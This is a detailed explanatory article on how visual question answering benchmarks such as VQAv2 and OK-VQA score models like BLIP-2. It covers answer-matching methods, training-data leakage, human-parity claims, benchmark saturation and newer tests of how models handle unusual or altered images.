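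Another method counts shared words. Changpinyo, Kukliansky and colleagues (2022), in *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions*, used it to check automatically generated questions, though not to mark models. Their measure, F1, combines precision, the share of one answer's words that appear in the other, with recall, the same share in the opposite direction:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

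Suppose the reference answer is "laying down on the ice", which has four words without the article. The answer "laying" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, so its F1 is 0.4. The answer "laying down" has a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.7. Changpinyo and colleagues set the pass mark by hand at 0.54, so "laying" fails and "laying down" passes, although the two answers mean the same thing.

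Learned similarity doesn't require answers to share words. A trained network turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the program measures how close the lists are. This handles many synonyms, but it can treat "the man on the left" and "the man on the right" as nearly identical.

Mañas and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge. Their method, LAVE, gives the judge the question, the reference answers, the model's answer and eight worked examples, but not the image. The judge writes a short justification and a rating from 1 to 3, which is converted to a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

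The table shows how closely each method agrees with human judgments, measured by Spearman correlation, which compares how the method and people rank the answers. A score of 100 would mean the two rankings were the same.

| Method | BLIP-2 on VQAv2 | BLIP-2 on OK-VQA | All models and datasets | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA accuracy | 71.54 | 48.65 | 60.13 | 91.37 | 56.64 |
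| VQA accuracy allowing small spelling differences | 73.23 | 47.65 | 63.91 | 89.56 | 59.33 |
| BERTScore (learned similarity) | 50.61 | 38.62 | 31.47 | 75.76 | 28.93 |
| S-BERTScore (learned similarity) | 60.44 | 47.84 | 56.61 | 83.62 | 52.53 |
| LAVE with Flan-T5 | 71.19 | 59.85 | 64.99 | 78.32 | 63.24 |
| LAVE with GPT-3.5 | 74.25 | 61.47 | 68.91 | 88.40 | 65.72 |

For BLIP-2, the GPT-3.5 judge improves on the VQA accuracy metric by less than three points on VQAv2 and by almost thirteen on OK-VQA. Clean-up also made a much larger difference on OK-VQA, so strict string comparison seems to distort scores on that benchmark more. On yes/no questions, plain string matching is closest to human judgments. Both learned measures do worse than VQA accuracy overall.

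No method could be expected to reach 100, because the workers often disagreed with each other. LLM judges also make mistakes that string matching would not. GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" as the answer to "What does this device generally do?" Such leniency is a particular problem for weak models. A version of BLIP trained on VG-QA and tested on VQAv2 was wrong more often than BLIP-2. On its answers, VQA accuracy agreed with people slightly better than the GPT-3.5 judge did, at 84.85 against 83.63.

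The Flan-T5 judge is also the language model that generates BLIP-2's answers, so it might accept some of BLIP-2's errors. A judge's verdicts also depend on its prompt. On a smaller set of answers, the Flan-T5 judge's agreement with people was 59.07 with one worked example and 66.74 with eight. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer judges probably make fewer of these mistakes.

A better language model doesn't fix bad reference answers, though. Mañas and colleagues checked 100 cases and found 12 they couldn't mark without seeing the image, because the annotators had missed a valid reply. In *Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering Version 2*, Reichman, Sundar and colleagues concluded that 41.4% of OK-VQA needed correcting and a further 10.6% removing. A judge that relies on the original answers will repeat many of those errors.

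### Why better marking would not measure reasoning

Most of these faults understate how many questions a model like BLIP-2 answers correctly, so better marking would raise its score. BLIP-2 would rightly get credit for noticing that the boat was on the street. But text-only baselines would also score higher, since a model that guesses "settee" without seeing the cat would get credit too. Both sets of answers would need to be marked again to find out how much more of BLIP-2's score would then depend on the image.

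Better marking would not fix most of the faults that make scores overstate reasoning. It could stop "yes" and "no" from both earning full credit on the same question, but it cannot distinguish a correct answer reached by inference from a lucky guess or a recalled fact. For example, a model that correctly answers "no" when asked whether some bears are in their natural habitat may have recognised a zoo enclosure, or it may have given the usual reply to questions worded this way. Even a perfect judge would have to give the answer full credit in both cases.

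The answers are also too short to show how a model reached them. *Fully Authentic Visual Question Answering Dataset from Online Communities* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average answer has 1.2 words on VQAv2 and 1.3 on OK-VQA, compared with 173 in its own dataset, which comes from online forums. Longer answers would give a judge more to examine, though they would not necessarily show the model's actual reasoning.

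Comparing a model's answers to related questions, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with sub-questions, gives better evidence. GQA has an additional measure of how consistent responses are across different questions, according to its Stanford website. VQA accuracy marks each answer separately, so a model that contradicts itself loses marks only for the one wrong answer.

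## Zero-shot scores, earlier exposure and saturation

Even with a perfect marking rule, a score wouldn't show what data a model had been trained on. Li and colleagues did not train BLIP-2 on either benchmark's questions, but they did train it on 129 million captioned images, some of them from COCO, the source of both benchmarks' photographs.

### What BLIP-2 had already seen

A model's training data may include the test photographs, human captions for them, other questions in the benchmark's style, or the test answers. These give very different advantages, and BLIP-2 had only some of them.

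BLIP-2 reused the training images of an earlier model, described in *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), including about 113,000 COCO photographs with 567,000 human captions. The 2014 COCO training set has only about 82,000 photographs, and COCO's test photographs have no public captions, so the other 31,000 or so almost certainly come from the validation set, which has about 40,000. Marino and colleagues took OK-VQA's test photographs from that validation set, so BLIP-2 had probably trained on about three quarters of them, captions included. The share may be higher, because BLIP-2 also trained on Visual Genome, a collection that overlaps with COCO according to *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017).

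VQAv2's test questions use COCO's separate test photographs, but copies of some are on the web. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) searched LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million web images, and found identical or nearly identical versions of 4.59% of COCO's test images. BLIP-2 was trained on only 115 million images from LAION, so its training data probably included fewer of these copies.

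| What BLIP-2 may have seen | VQAv2 test | OK-VQA test |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs | A few percent, as web copies | Probably about three quarters |
| Human captions for them | None known | Probably about three quarters |
| Questions in the benchmark's style | None known | None known |
| The test answers | Not public | Public, but not part of BLIP-2's image data |

Seeing the photographs beforehand seems to have helped BLIP-2 little on VQAv2. The benchmark's validation questions also use COCO's validation photographs, so BLIP-2 should score clearly higher on them than on the test questions if exposure matters much. The FlanT5-XXL version scored 65.2% on validation and 65.0% on test-dev, and FlanT5-XL scored 63.1% and 63.0%. Only the OPT versions showed a larger gap, for example 54.3% against 52.6% for OPT-6.7B. The two sets of questions seem about equally hard, since *Human-Adversarial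 Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge scored 73.51% on a subset of the validation questions and 73.56% on test-dev.

This comparison isn't possible for OK-VQA, where all the test photographs come from the validation set. Captions could also matter more there, since GPT-3 scored 46.9% with a caption in place of the image. Comparing BLIP-2's scores on the photographs it trained on with its scores on the rest would test this. BLIP-2 is unlikely to have memorised many captions, though. Li and colleagues' batch sizes imply that the FlanT5 versions processed about 540 million images during training, so an average image appeared only about four times.

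BLIP-2 was also trained on many captions in COCO's style. A captioning program that had been trained on COCO wrote many of the captions for BLIP-2's web images. For one photograph, this program replaced the web text "from bridge near my house" with "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". Captions like this name the objects and the setting, which many VQAv2 questions also ask about.

Practice of this kind can raise a score without exposing any test item. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, trained the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 with and without COCO's training captions. They then showed both versions other COCO photographs and asked them to fill in the missing word in each caption. COCO training raised accuracy from 32.5% to about 38%. When they reworded the captions by translating them into Chinese and back, accuracy still rose, from 31.9% to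 34.9%.

Training a model on a benchmark's test questions and answers raises its score much more than training it on the benchmark's training set. When Song and colleagues added 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, to LLaVA's training data, the model's ScienceQA score rose from 61.4% to around 70%. Adding 2,000 of the benchmark's training questions instead raised it only to 64.3%.

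Ramos and colleagues found a similar difference on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. They tested a model on photographs that had near-copies in its training data. The model had learned the near-copies' labels along with the pictures, so it scored 96.06% when the near-copy had the same label as the test photograph and 30.99% when it had a different one, compared with about 80% on a random sample.

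A model trained on LAION without ImageNet's labels scored about 13 points higher on ImageNet photographs with near-copies in LAION than on a random sample. These photographs made up less than 5% of the benchmark, so excluding them lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points. BLIP-2 was also exposed to VQAv2's test photographs without the benchmark's labels, and the effect was probably similarly small.

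*The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023) reports suspected leakage because BLIP-2 and GPT-3 answered some questions correctly without a usable image. GPT-3 scored 35.88% on VQAv2 this way, but text-only models can reach such scores by guessing. BLIP-2, given an all-black picture, scored only 1.46% on VQAv2 and 2.93% on OK-VQA, which gives little sign of memorised answers. BLIP-2's scores are also too low to be fair text-only baselines, perhaps because it was describing the black picture.

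Newer benchmarks have this problem too. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) compared three of them with common training sets and found matches for up to 84.46% of a benchmark's images. It used a looser threshold than Ramos and colleagues, so some matches may only be similar pictures.

### The same image encoder with a different language model

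BLIP-2's score depends far more on its language model than on any plausible leak. The table compares two versions that share an image encoder, ViT-g, but use different language models. One uses OPT-6.7B and the other uses FlanT5-XL, which is roughly half the size.

| Test | OPT-6.7B | FlanT5-XL | FlanT5-XL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, zero-shot | 52.6 | 63.0 | 10.4 |
| GQA, zero-shot | 36.4 | 44.2 | 7.8 |
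| OK-VQA, zero-shot | 36.4 | 40.7 | 4.3 |
| VQAv2, after training on it | 82.19 | 81.55 | −0.64 |

If FlanT5-XL outscored OPT because it reasons better, we would expect its lead to be largest on GQA, where many questions take several steps. But its lead in points is smaller on GQA than on VQAv2, and on both benchmarks the lead is roughly a fifth of OPT's score. This pattern isn't evidence of better reasoning, though it doesn't rule it out, since the benchmarks differ in other ways.

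Long replies don't explain much of the gap either. When Awal and colleagues extracted a short answer from each model's reply, FlanT5-XL still led by 9.3 points on VQAv2. But a short answer can still be the wrong kind, since OPT lacks FlanT5's instruction training and may continue the question as if it were a passage instead of answering it.

The last row of the table shows that the gap disappeared when Li and colleagues trained both versions on VQAv2. They trained the Q-Former and the image encoder but kept the language models frozen, so OPT reached 82.19% with the same parameters that had given 52.6% zero-shot. Its low zero-shot score therefore didn't reflect a fixed limit on what it could contribute. The higher score doesn't prove that OPT could already reason about images, because the trained version's Q-Former also received the question and could do part of the work before passing anything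 to OPT. The photographs also had a higher resolution.

In *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation*, Lu, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) show how much a prompt can change the behaviour of the FlanT5-XL version of BLIP-2. Some of their questions were absurd for the picture, so they allowed the answer "does not apply". BLIP-2 then gave that answer to 74.9% of all questions. It scored 5.70% on questions about colour, compared with 62.13% for its successor InstructBLIP. BLIP-2's VQAv2 results show that it can recognise colours, so the low score reflects how it responded to the prompt.

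FlanT5-XL's ten-point lead probably comes mainly from its ability to follow instructions. A cleaner test would compare one language model before and after instruction training, keeping everything else the same.

### Training on the benchmark

Many later models trained on VQAv2, so their scores on it are not zero-shot. One is LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its training data included questions from VQAv2, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA. It scored 78.5% on VQAv2 with a seven-billion-parameter language model and 80.0% with a larger one.

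Liu and colleagues mark these scores with an asterisk and explain that the model had seen the benchmark's training data. But the same table lists BLIP-2's 65.0% without one, and a reader who misses the asterisks could mistake the 15-point difference for progress in visual ability. The table also lists the wrong language model for BLIP-2, Vicuna-13B instead of FlanT5-XXL, and this error matters because results depend so much on the language model.

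Training on VQAv2 teaches a model, among other things, to answer briefly. At an early stage of its training, LLaVA answered a question about the colour of a man's shirt with "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." When Liu and colleagues added an instruction to use a single word or phrase, it answered "Yellow," which would normally earn credit where the full sentence would not.

This practice also helps on other benchmarks. The original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, and MME, a test of perception, contains only yes/no questions. Adding VQAv2 to LLaVA's training data raised its MME score from 809.6 to 1197.0, and adding the instruction about format raised it further to 1323.8.

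Training a model too much on short answers can make it less useful for other tasks. Liu and colleagues asked InstructBLIP, which was also trained on VQAv2, to explain in detail whether a picture was unusual, and it answered only "yes". That answer might earn full credit on VQAv2, but it doesn't show whether the model identified what was unusual.

The next table shows VQAv2 scores over time. The leaderboard scores come from *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which presented Alibaba's AliceMind-MMU system. The rest come from Li and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues. Some scores are for test-dev and others for test-standard, the portion used for official rankings, but models usually score almost the same on both.

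| Year | Model | Trained on VQAv2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | LXMERT | Yes | 74.34 |
| 2021 | VinVL | Yes | 77.45 |
| 2021 | AliceMind-MMU | Yes | 81.26 |
| 2022 | Flamingo-80B | No | 56.3 |
| 2022 | Flamingo-80B | Yes | 82.10 |
| 2022 | BEiT-3 | Yes | 84.03 |
| 2023 | BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL | No | 65.0 |
| 2023 | BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B | Yes | 82.30 |
| 2023 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Yes | 80.0 |
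| 2023 | PaLI-X-55B | Yes | 86.1 |

BLIP-2's 65.0% was a strong zero-shot result, but it was nine points below what LXMERT had scored in 2019 after training on the benchmark.

### Human accuracy and the claim of parity

Yan and colleagues report that people score 80.83% on test-standard under the same marking rule, and Sheng and colleagues report 80.78% on test-dev. People score far below 100% mainly because they word their answers differently or disagree, and an answer earns credit only if it matches what others wrote.

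In the earlier example, which asks what a cat is lying on, comparing each annotator with the other nine gives full credit to the four who wrote "couch", two thirds to the three who wrote "sofa", one third to the two who wrote "furniture" and nothing to the one who wrote "cushion". The annotators average 67%, although most of them were right, while a model that answers "couch" scores 100%.

A model can therefore score above human accuracy by learning which wording is most common, without detecting anything in the images that people miss. The highest possible score comes from giving the best-matching answer to every question, and PaLI-X's result shows that this maximum is at least 86.1%.

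In 2021, Yan and colleagues reported that AliceMind-MMU had reached human parity, scoring 81.26% against 80.83% for humans. The claim is much less impressive when the scores are broken down by answer type.

| Type of answer | People | AliceMind-MMU |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 95.48 | 93.55 |
| Number | 81.29 | 72.01 |
| Other | 67.97 | 72.67 |

People scored higher than AliceMind-MMU on yes/no questions and much higher on number questions. AliceMind-MMU made up the difference on the remaining questions, where the wording of answers varies most and a model gains most from knowing the usual answer. Its main component was trained on VQAv2's questions and chose from a fixed list of 3,129 answers.

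The system was also closely tailored to the benchmark. Its main component combined 46 models by voting, and two others handled questions about written text and clocks. Yan and colleagues had people label thousands of pictures of clocks to train the clock reader. The engineering is good, and the system matched the human score, but that score is a weak standard for reasoning.

To test what near-human scores on VQAv2 meant, Sheng and colleagues asked crowd workers to fool the model that won the 2020 challenge. The workers wrote questions about COCO photographs, saw the model's answers immediately and kept trying until it made a mistake. This took about five attempts and four minutes on average. Other people then checked the questions, leaving 28,522 that the model had answered wrongly.

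Most of the models then tested scored around 70% on VQAv2 but only 25% to 34% on the new questions. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 27.39%. People scored 91.18% on the new questions, higher than their score on VQAv2, perhaps because the new questions were more specific.

Some drop was inevitable, because Sheng and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered incorrectly. But a second copy of that model, trained separately, scored just 26.64%, so the questions weren't hard only because of a quirk in one copy. Many of them depend on small details, such as the number of cartoon drawings on a cat's tie, or on writing, and the best model was one designed to read text, so they are not mainly a test of reasoning. Models from 2021 could therefore come close to human accuracy on VQAv2 and still miss much of what people see in similar photographs.

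### When scores stop being informative

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. As scores rise, faulty reference answers account for a larger share of the points that models lose. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have reference answers that no correct reply would match. Those questions account for one seventh of the points lost by a model that scores 65%, and more than a third of those lost by a model that scores 86%.

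For *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 23,250 questions from 18 newer, widely used benchmarks. On 49.7% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was above 90%, so those questions barely distinguished between them. All 12 models failed on 695 questions, and a manual check found that 27.8% of these were defective. After removing the questions that models could answer too easily or without the image, Yuan and colleagues found faults in almost 18% of the rest.

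Gaps between models also shrink after training on VQAv2. Flamingo-80B then scored 82.00% on test-dev, BLIP-2 82.19% and CoCa 82.30%, whereas Flamingo and BLIP-2 had been 8.7 points apart zero-shot. A difference of 0.2 points may be statistically reliable on a test this large, but it is too small to show which model is better at any particular skill, and rewording the prompt can change a score by far more.

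BLIP-2's zero-shot scores were not near saturation. Its 65.0% on VQAv2 was about 16 points below human accuracy and 21 below PaLI-X's later score, and replacing its language model changed the result by ten points. VQAv2 scores were saturated from about 2021 onwards for models that had trained on the benchmark. *DARE* (Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, 2024) still described performance on VQAv2 as approaching human level, although AliceMind-MMU had passed the human score three years earlier.

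OK-VQA is harder to judge, because it doesn't seem to have an agreed human score. BLIP-2's 45.9% was 17 points below the 62.9% that InstructBLIP reached with training and search results, so there was room to improve. But if about half of the questions need correcting or removing, as Reichman and colleagues concluded, scores could level off well before models have mastered the task.

A benchmark can also separate models without measuring anything useful. The OK-VQA scores from October 2026 were far apart, but the models' ranking changed when the prompt included four examples, so much of the spread probably reflected differences in answer style.

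### Who still reports the scores

Researchers still use both benchmarks in 2026, mostly to study open models or compare methods. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) use VQAv2 to find out where image information joins the text inside a network. Their scores, from June 2026, are among the latest available.

| Model | VQAv2 score |
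|---|---|
| Cambrian-8B | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 82.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 79.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 73.6 |

These scores use exact match and at most 5,000 questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the official ones. At that sample size, chance alone can move a score by about a point in either direction, which is more than the gap between the top two models. The largest model scored lowest, which seems more likely to be due to differences in training data or answer style than to weaker visual perception.

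Developers of newer models tend to report results on other benchmarks. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) reports general visual question answering results on benchmarks including MMStar, MMBench, SeedBench and CV-Bench. Neither VQAv2 nor OK-VQA is among the 18 widely used benchmarks that Yuan and colleagues examined. The strongest commercial models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on either.

The older benchmarks have probably lasted because they are convenient. Lu and colleagues point out that the most popular datasets for testing vision-language models are some of the earliest, despite their well-known faults. The team had built several more detailed datasets between 2017 and 2019, but hardly anyone used them for the new models. Other researchers told the team this was because the test sets were too large and weren't included in the standard testing software.

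## How the same model handles unusual images

BLIP-2's scores on VQAv2 and OK-VQA come almost entirely from ordinary photographs, in which boats float on water and bananas are yellow. A model that has learned what is normal can answer many questions about such photographs without checking them for exceptions. This shortcut gives wrong answers when an image is unusual, so unusual images can show how much a model relies on it.

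### Why VQAv2 has few anomalies

Balancing VQAv2 could have added some unusual images. To find a second answer to "What color is the banana?", workers needed a photograph of a banana that wasn't yellow, which is rare in COCO. Goyal and colleagues examined the 22% of questions for which workers found no second photograph and noticed two typical causes. Sometimes the object was so small that none of the 24 similar photographs contained it. In other cases, as with the banana, the scene that would have changed the answer was rare. They expected a longer list of photographs to help only partly, because COCO may not contain any picture for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes".

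The paper doesn't report how many of the questions had each cause, so the 22% isn't a count of missing anomalies. But it does mean the balancing tended to fail where common sense already predicts the answer.

Vision models are worse at recognising objects in even slightly unusual surroundings. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) counted how often COCO's 80 kinds of object appear in the same photograph. Toasters often appear with microwaves, rarely with cars and never with giraffes. They then tested five types of vision model on other COCO photographs. Every type scored lower when an object appeared with others it rarely accompanies, by 5.4 to 11.0 points. The gap was smaller for larger models, but none eliminated it. A combination like a toaster and a car is only uncommon, so a stranger image might cause a larger drop. Familiar surroundings probably help models on VQAv2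 too.

VQAv2 has some unusual images, such as the boat on the street that BLIP-2 described correctly without getting credit. But a few questions about such images hardly affect a score averaged over hundreds of thousands of questions.

### Images made to break common sense

The best-known test of BLIP-2 on anomalies is WHOOPS!, which Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues introduced in *Breaking Common Sense* in 2023. They hired 30 designers to make 500 strange images with text-to-image programs such as Midjourney. Each designer started with two things that go together, such as Albert Einstein and a notebook, and replaced one to make the combination implausible, for example by giving Einstein a smartphone. Each image took about 25 attempts. The designer had to check that nothing else in the image was odd and that three other people understood what was wrong.

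The images are unusual for many reasons, which the researchers sorted into 26 categories. One image shows a candle burning inside a sealed bottle, where it would run out of oxygen, and another shows a panda catching salmon, although pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo.

WHOOPS! has four tasks. In the first, a model explains in one sentence what makes an image weird. In an easier version, it only has to tell 100 of the weird images from 100 normal counterparts, such as Einstein with his notebook. In the second, it writes a caption. In the third, it has to prefer a detailed caption, "A panda bear is fishing for salmon", to a vaguer one that says only "bear". In the fourth, it answers short questions, such as "What is catching salmon in a stream?"

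Bitton-Guetta and colleagues tested BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL, the version that scored 65.0% on VQAv2 and 45.9% on OK-VQA. They tested it zero-shot and after fine-tuning it on part of WHOOPS!. The table leaves out captions, and all figures are percentages.

| Task | BLIP-2, zero-shot | BLIP-2, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling weird images from normal ones | 50 | 73 | 92 |
| Explanations that human judges accepted | 0 | 27 | 95 |
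| Questions, by exact match | 15 | 21 | |
| Questions, by learned matching | 55 | 57 | |
| Preferring the detailed caption | 71 | 84 | |

Zero-shot BLIP-2 did no better than chance at telling weird images from normal ones, and the judges rejected all its explanations. It scored higher, 71%, at choosing detailed captions, but this task is a poor test of fine-tuned models. When Bitton-Guetta and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BLIP-2 with blank images, it scored 94%, higher than any model that received the pictures. It had probably learned to choose whichever caption gave more detail.

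### Failing to see and failing to explain

A model can fail to explain an anomaly because it didn't detect it or because it doesn't know why the scene is odd. Captions help separate these causes. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues had BLIP-2 caption 300 pictures, made up of weird images, normal synthetic versions of them and similar real photographs. Human judges accepted about 89% of its captions for both the normal synthetic images and the real photographs, but only 49% for the weird images. BLIP-2 therefore had little trouble with synthetic images when they showed normal scenes.

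One weird image shows a person ice-skating on a wooden parquet floor. BLIP-2 captioned it "a person is skating on an ice rink", replacing the wooden floor with the ice one would normally expect. The caption doesn't show whether the Q-Former failed to pass on the floor's appearance or the language model didn't use it.

To test the explaining separately, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues gave GPT-3 written descriptions instead of the images. Judges accepted 33% of its explanations when it worked from BLIP-2's captions and 68% when it worked from human-written descriptions, compared with 95% for people. Better descriptions helped, but GPT-3 still did worse than people, so both the captioning and the explaining fell short.

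These figures fit together well. If GPT-3 can explain 68% of correctly described images and BLIP-2 describes 49% of them correctly, we would expect about

0.49 × 0.68 = 33%

of the explanations to be right when GPT-3 works from BLIP-2's captions. The exact agreement is partly luck, because the captions and explanations don't cover the same set of images. But it suggests that wrong captions account for most of the difference between 33% and 68%.

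One image shows a wolf howling in bright sunshine. BLIP-2's caption put the wolf on a rock "at sunset", and GPT-3 then wrote that howling at sunset isn't typical of wild wolves, which misses that the bright daylight is the unusual part. When given a human description that mentioned the bright, sunny day, GPT-3 wrote that wolves are usually most active at night.

The person who described the picture had already picked out the two things that clash, the wolf and the sunshine, from everything visible in it. WHOOPS! captions are supposed to include both parts of the odd combination, so the 68% probably overstates how well GPT-3 would notice an anomaly in a full description of the scene, including its irrelevant details.

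GPT-3's score with the human descriptions also doesn't show how well FlanT5-XXL, the language model inside BLIP-2, would do with them. Llama-2-7b, a much smaller model than GPT-3, did about as well with those descriptions when GPT-4 marked the answers (71% against 70%). FlanT5-XXL has 11 billion parameters, so it isn't obviously too small to explain these images. It might have explained many of them with the right facts in its prompt, but Bitton-Guetta and colleagues report no such test.

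The type of anomaly also mattered. Fine-tuned BLIP-2 and GPT-3 working from BLIP-2's captions both did well on objects in unsuitable places, such as a snowman on a sunny beach, but badly on objects from the wrong period, as in an image of women in Renaissance clothing taking a selfie. A model could flag the snowman just because snowmen and beaches rarely occur together. Selfies and elaborate dresses are a less unlikely pair, so the model would also have to work out the date of the clothes.

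### Is zero a fair score?

BLIP-2 was at a disadvantage in the explanation task because it learned from captions to connect images with text, and its usual VQA settings favour short answers. Asked about the wolf, the zero-shot version wrote "the wolf is howling at the sun," which mentions both parts of the anomaly but doesn't explain it. After fine-tuning, it wrote that wolves usually howl at night, not during the day.

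The fine-tuning used only about 300 images at a time and changed only the Q-Former. This could hardly have taught BLIP-2 how wolves behave, so its language model almost certainly knew already. BLIP-2 therefore scored zero partly because it did not give the kind of reply the task required. The fine-tuned score of 27% is a better estimate of what it could explain, which is less than a third of the human score.

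For the questions, however, the form of the answers doesn't explain BLIP-2's low score. Fine-tuning raised the score only from 55% to 57% under learned matching, which accepts different wordings. If BLIP-2 had been giving good answers in the wrong form, fine-tuning should have helped more.

The 55% is not directly comparable with BLIP-2's 65.0% on VQAv2, because the two benchmarks use different scoring rules and a program wrote the WHOOPS! questions from human captions. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues also removed about 30% of the questions because FlanT5-XL could answer them without the image. FlanT5-XL is the language model in a smaller version of BLIP-2, so this filter removed many of the questions that BLIP-2 could have guessed. VQAv2 had no such filter. Even after fine-tuning with blank images, BLIP-2 scored only 24% on the remaining questions.

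The questions don't test whether a model notices anomalies, either. One of them, "How many walruses are swimming in the jungle?", already describes the anomaly, so the model only has to count. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* adds that the questions have no strong language priors, so an unusual picture doesn't necessarily make the expected answer wrong. The fall from 89% to 49% on captions is much better evidence, because it compares weird images with normal versions of the same scenes.

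### Anomalies in everyday scenes

The images in WHOOPS! are artificial, and each has one clear oddity. For CAVE, Bhagwatkar and colleagues collected real photographs and screenshots from four Reddit forums where people post confusing, irritating or unsafe things. Of CAVE's 361 images, 309 contain at least one anomaly and 52 are normal. Half of the anomalies cover less than about a sixth of the picture.

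A model has to describe every anomaly it finds. Its F1 score combines the share of its reported anomalies that are real with the share of real anomalies it reports. GPT-4o, the best of the eight models, scored 51.2%, and 56.6% when Bhagwatkar and colleagues told it to plan, describe the main elements and reason step by step.

Explaining the anomalies was much easier. When told what the anomaly was and asked why it was abnormal, all eight models succeeded more than 80% of the time, with GPT-4o reaching 88.0%. As with GPT-3 on WHOOPS!, models seem to have much of the necessary knowledge but often fail to apply it until someone points out the anomaly.

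GPT-4o's false alarms also show both kinds of failure. With the plain prompt, 44% came from misperceiving the picture, such as reporting a missing chair when every place had one. Another 49% came from bad reasoning about something it had perceived correctly, and the rest combined the two. With the step-by-step prompt, the share from bad reasoning fell to 32% and the share from misperception rose to 68%. Telling GPT-4o to reason may have helped it judge what is normal, but it couldn't correct details the model had misperceived.

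GPT-4o's 57% is measured against a list of anomalies that experts settled after five workers had examined each image. One person looking once would probably miss some too, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-4o is 57% as good as a person. GPT-4o also judged whether two descriptions referred to the same anomaly, and it agreed with people on 90% of the 50 pairs they checked.

Spotting a problem is harder when nobody has said there is one. *LADBench* (Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2026) measured this with more than 1,000 synthetic images, such as a mailbox in the middle of a road or a toddler feeding an alligator at a zoo. A model first received only the image. If its reply didn't mention the anomaly, it was then told that something was wrong. If it failed again, it got a hint about the category of the image.

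The table gives the share of anomalies each model had found by the end of each step, calculated from the published success rates. The last column gives the share of 100 normal photographs in which the model reported a fault after being wrongly told in the prompt that there was one.

| Model | Image only | Told something is wrong | Given a hint | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 78% | 87% | 70% |
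| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 69% | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 73% | 84% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27% | 44% | 60% | 98% |

The official score gives full credit for the first step, two thirds for the second and one third for the last. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 70.1%, although Gemini 3 Flash found more anomalies unprompted. A small language model marked the answers. After correcting for the marking mistakes that people found in a sample, Kondapalli and colleagues estimated that Gemini would lead with 76.6%.

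The low scores in the first column don't prove that the models missed the anomalies, since describing the image is a reasonable response when there is no question to answer. The false alarms are more worrying. GPT-5 invented an anomaly in nine of every ten normal photographs when the prompt falsely claimed there was one, but reported none in the same photographs without that claim. When a third prompt only suggested a possible anomaly and told it to look closely, it judged 99% of the normal photographs correctly. How often GPT-5 reports an anomaly therefore depends heavily on what the prompt tells it to expect, which makes its successes after such a prompt less impressive.

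### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Another approach is to change one detail of a familiar object and ask a simple question about it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and an extra row to game boards, and removed pieces from chessboards. They also used flags, optical illusions and patterned grids. They tested five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

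All five models answered every question about the unaltered objects correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17.05% on the altered images and only 2.12% on those of animals. About three quarters of their answers matched the usual version of the object, such as four legs for a five-legged dog.

Counting legs is a perception question under Selvaraju and colleagues' definition. A model that gets it wrong has failed at visual grounding, but has not necessarily reasoned badly. It may even have reasoned too readily from "this is a dog" to "it has four legs". Ordinary photographs hide this failure because counting a normal dog's legs gives the same answer as recalling the usual number.

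The models apparently had the information they needed. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders used in vision-language models, and it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. Removing the background from the altered images raised the five models' average from 17.05% to 38.14%, probably because it made the usual object harder to recognise. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image barely helped.

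Some of these tasks are hard for people too, whose scores under a time limit ranged from about 45% to 96%. A later test, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), was easy for people, so difficulty is much less likely to explain the models' mistakes on it. It has 554 pairs of normal and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four, and most of the numbers are small. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen vision-language models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their mistakes on altered images, the models gave the usual number for that object.

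If the models were just bad at counting, their wrong answers should have been more varied. The models were also more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one. They gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when an animal had lost a leg, but only about a quarter to a third of the time when a part had been added.

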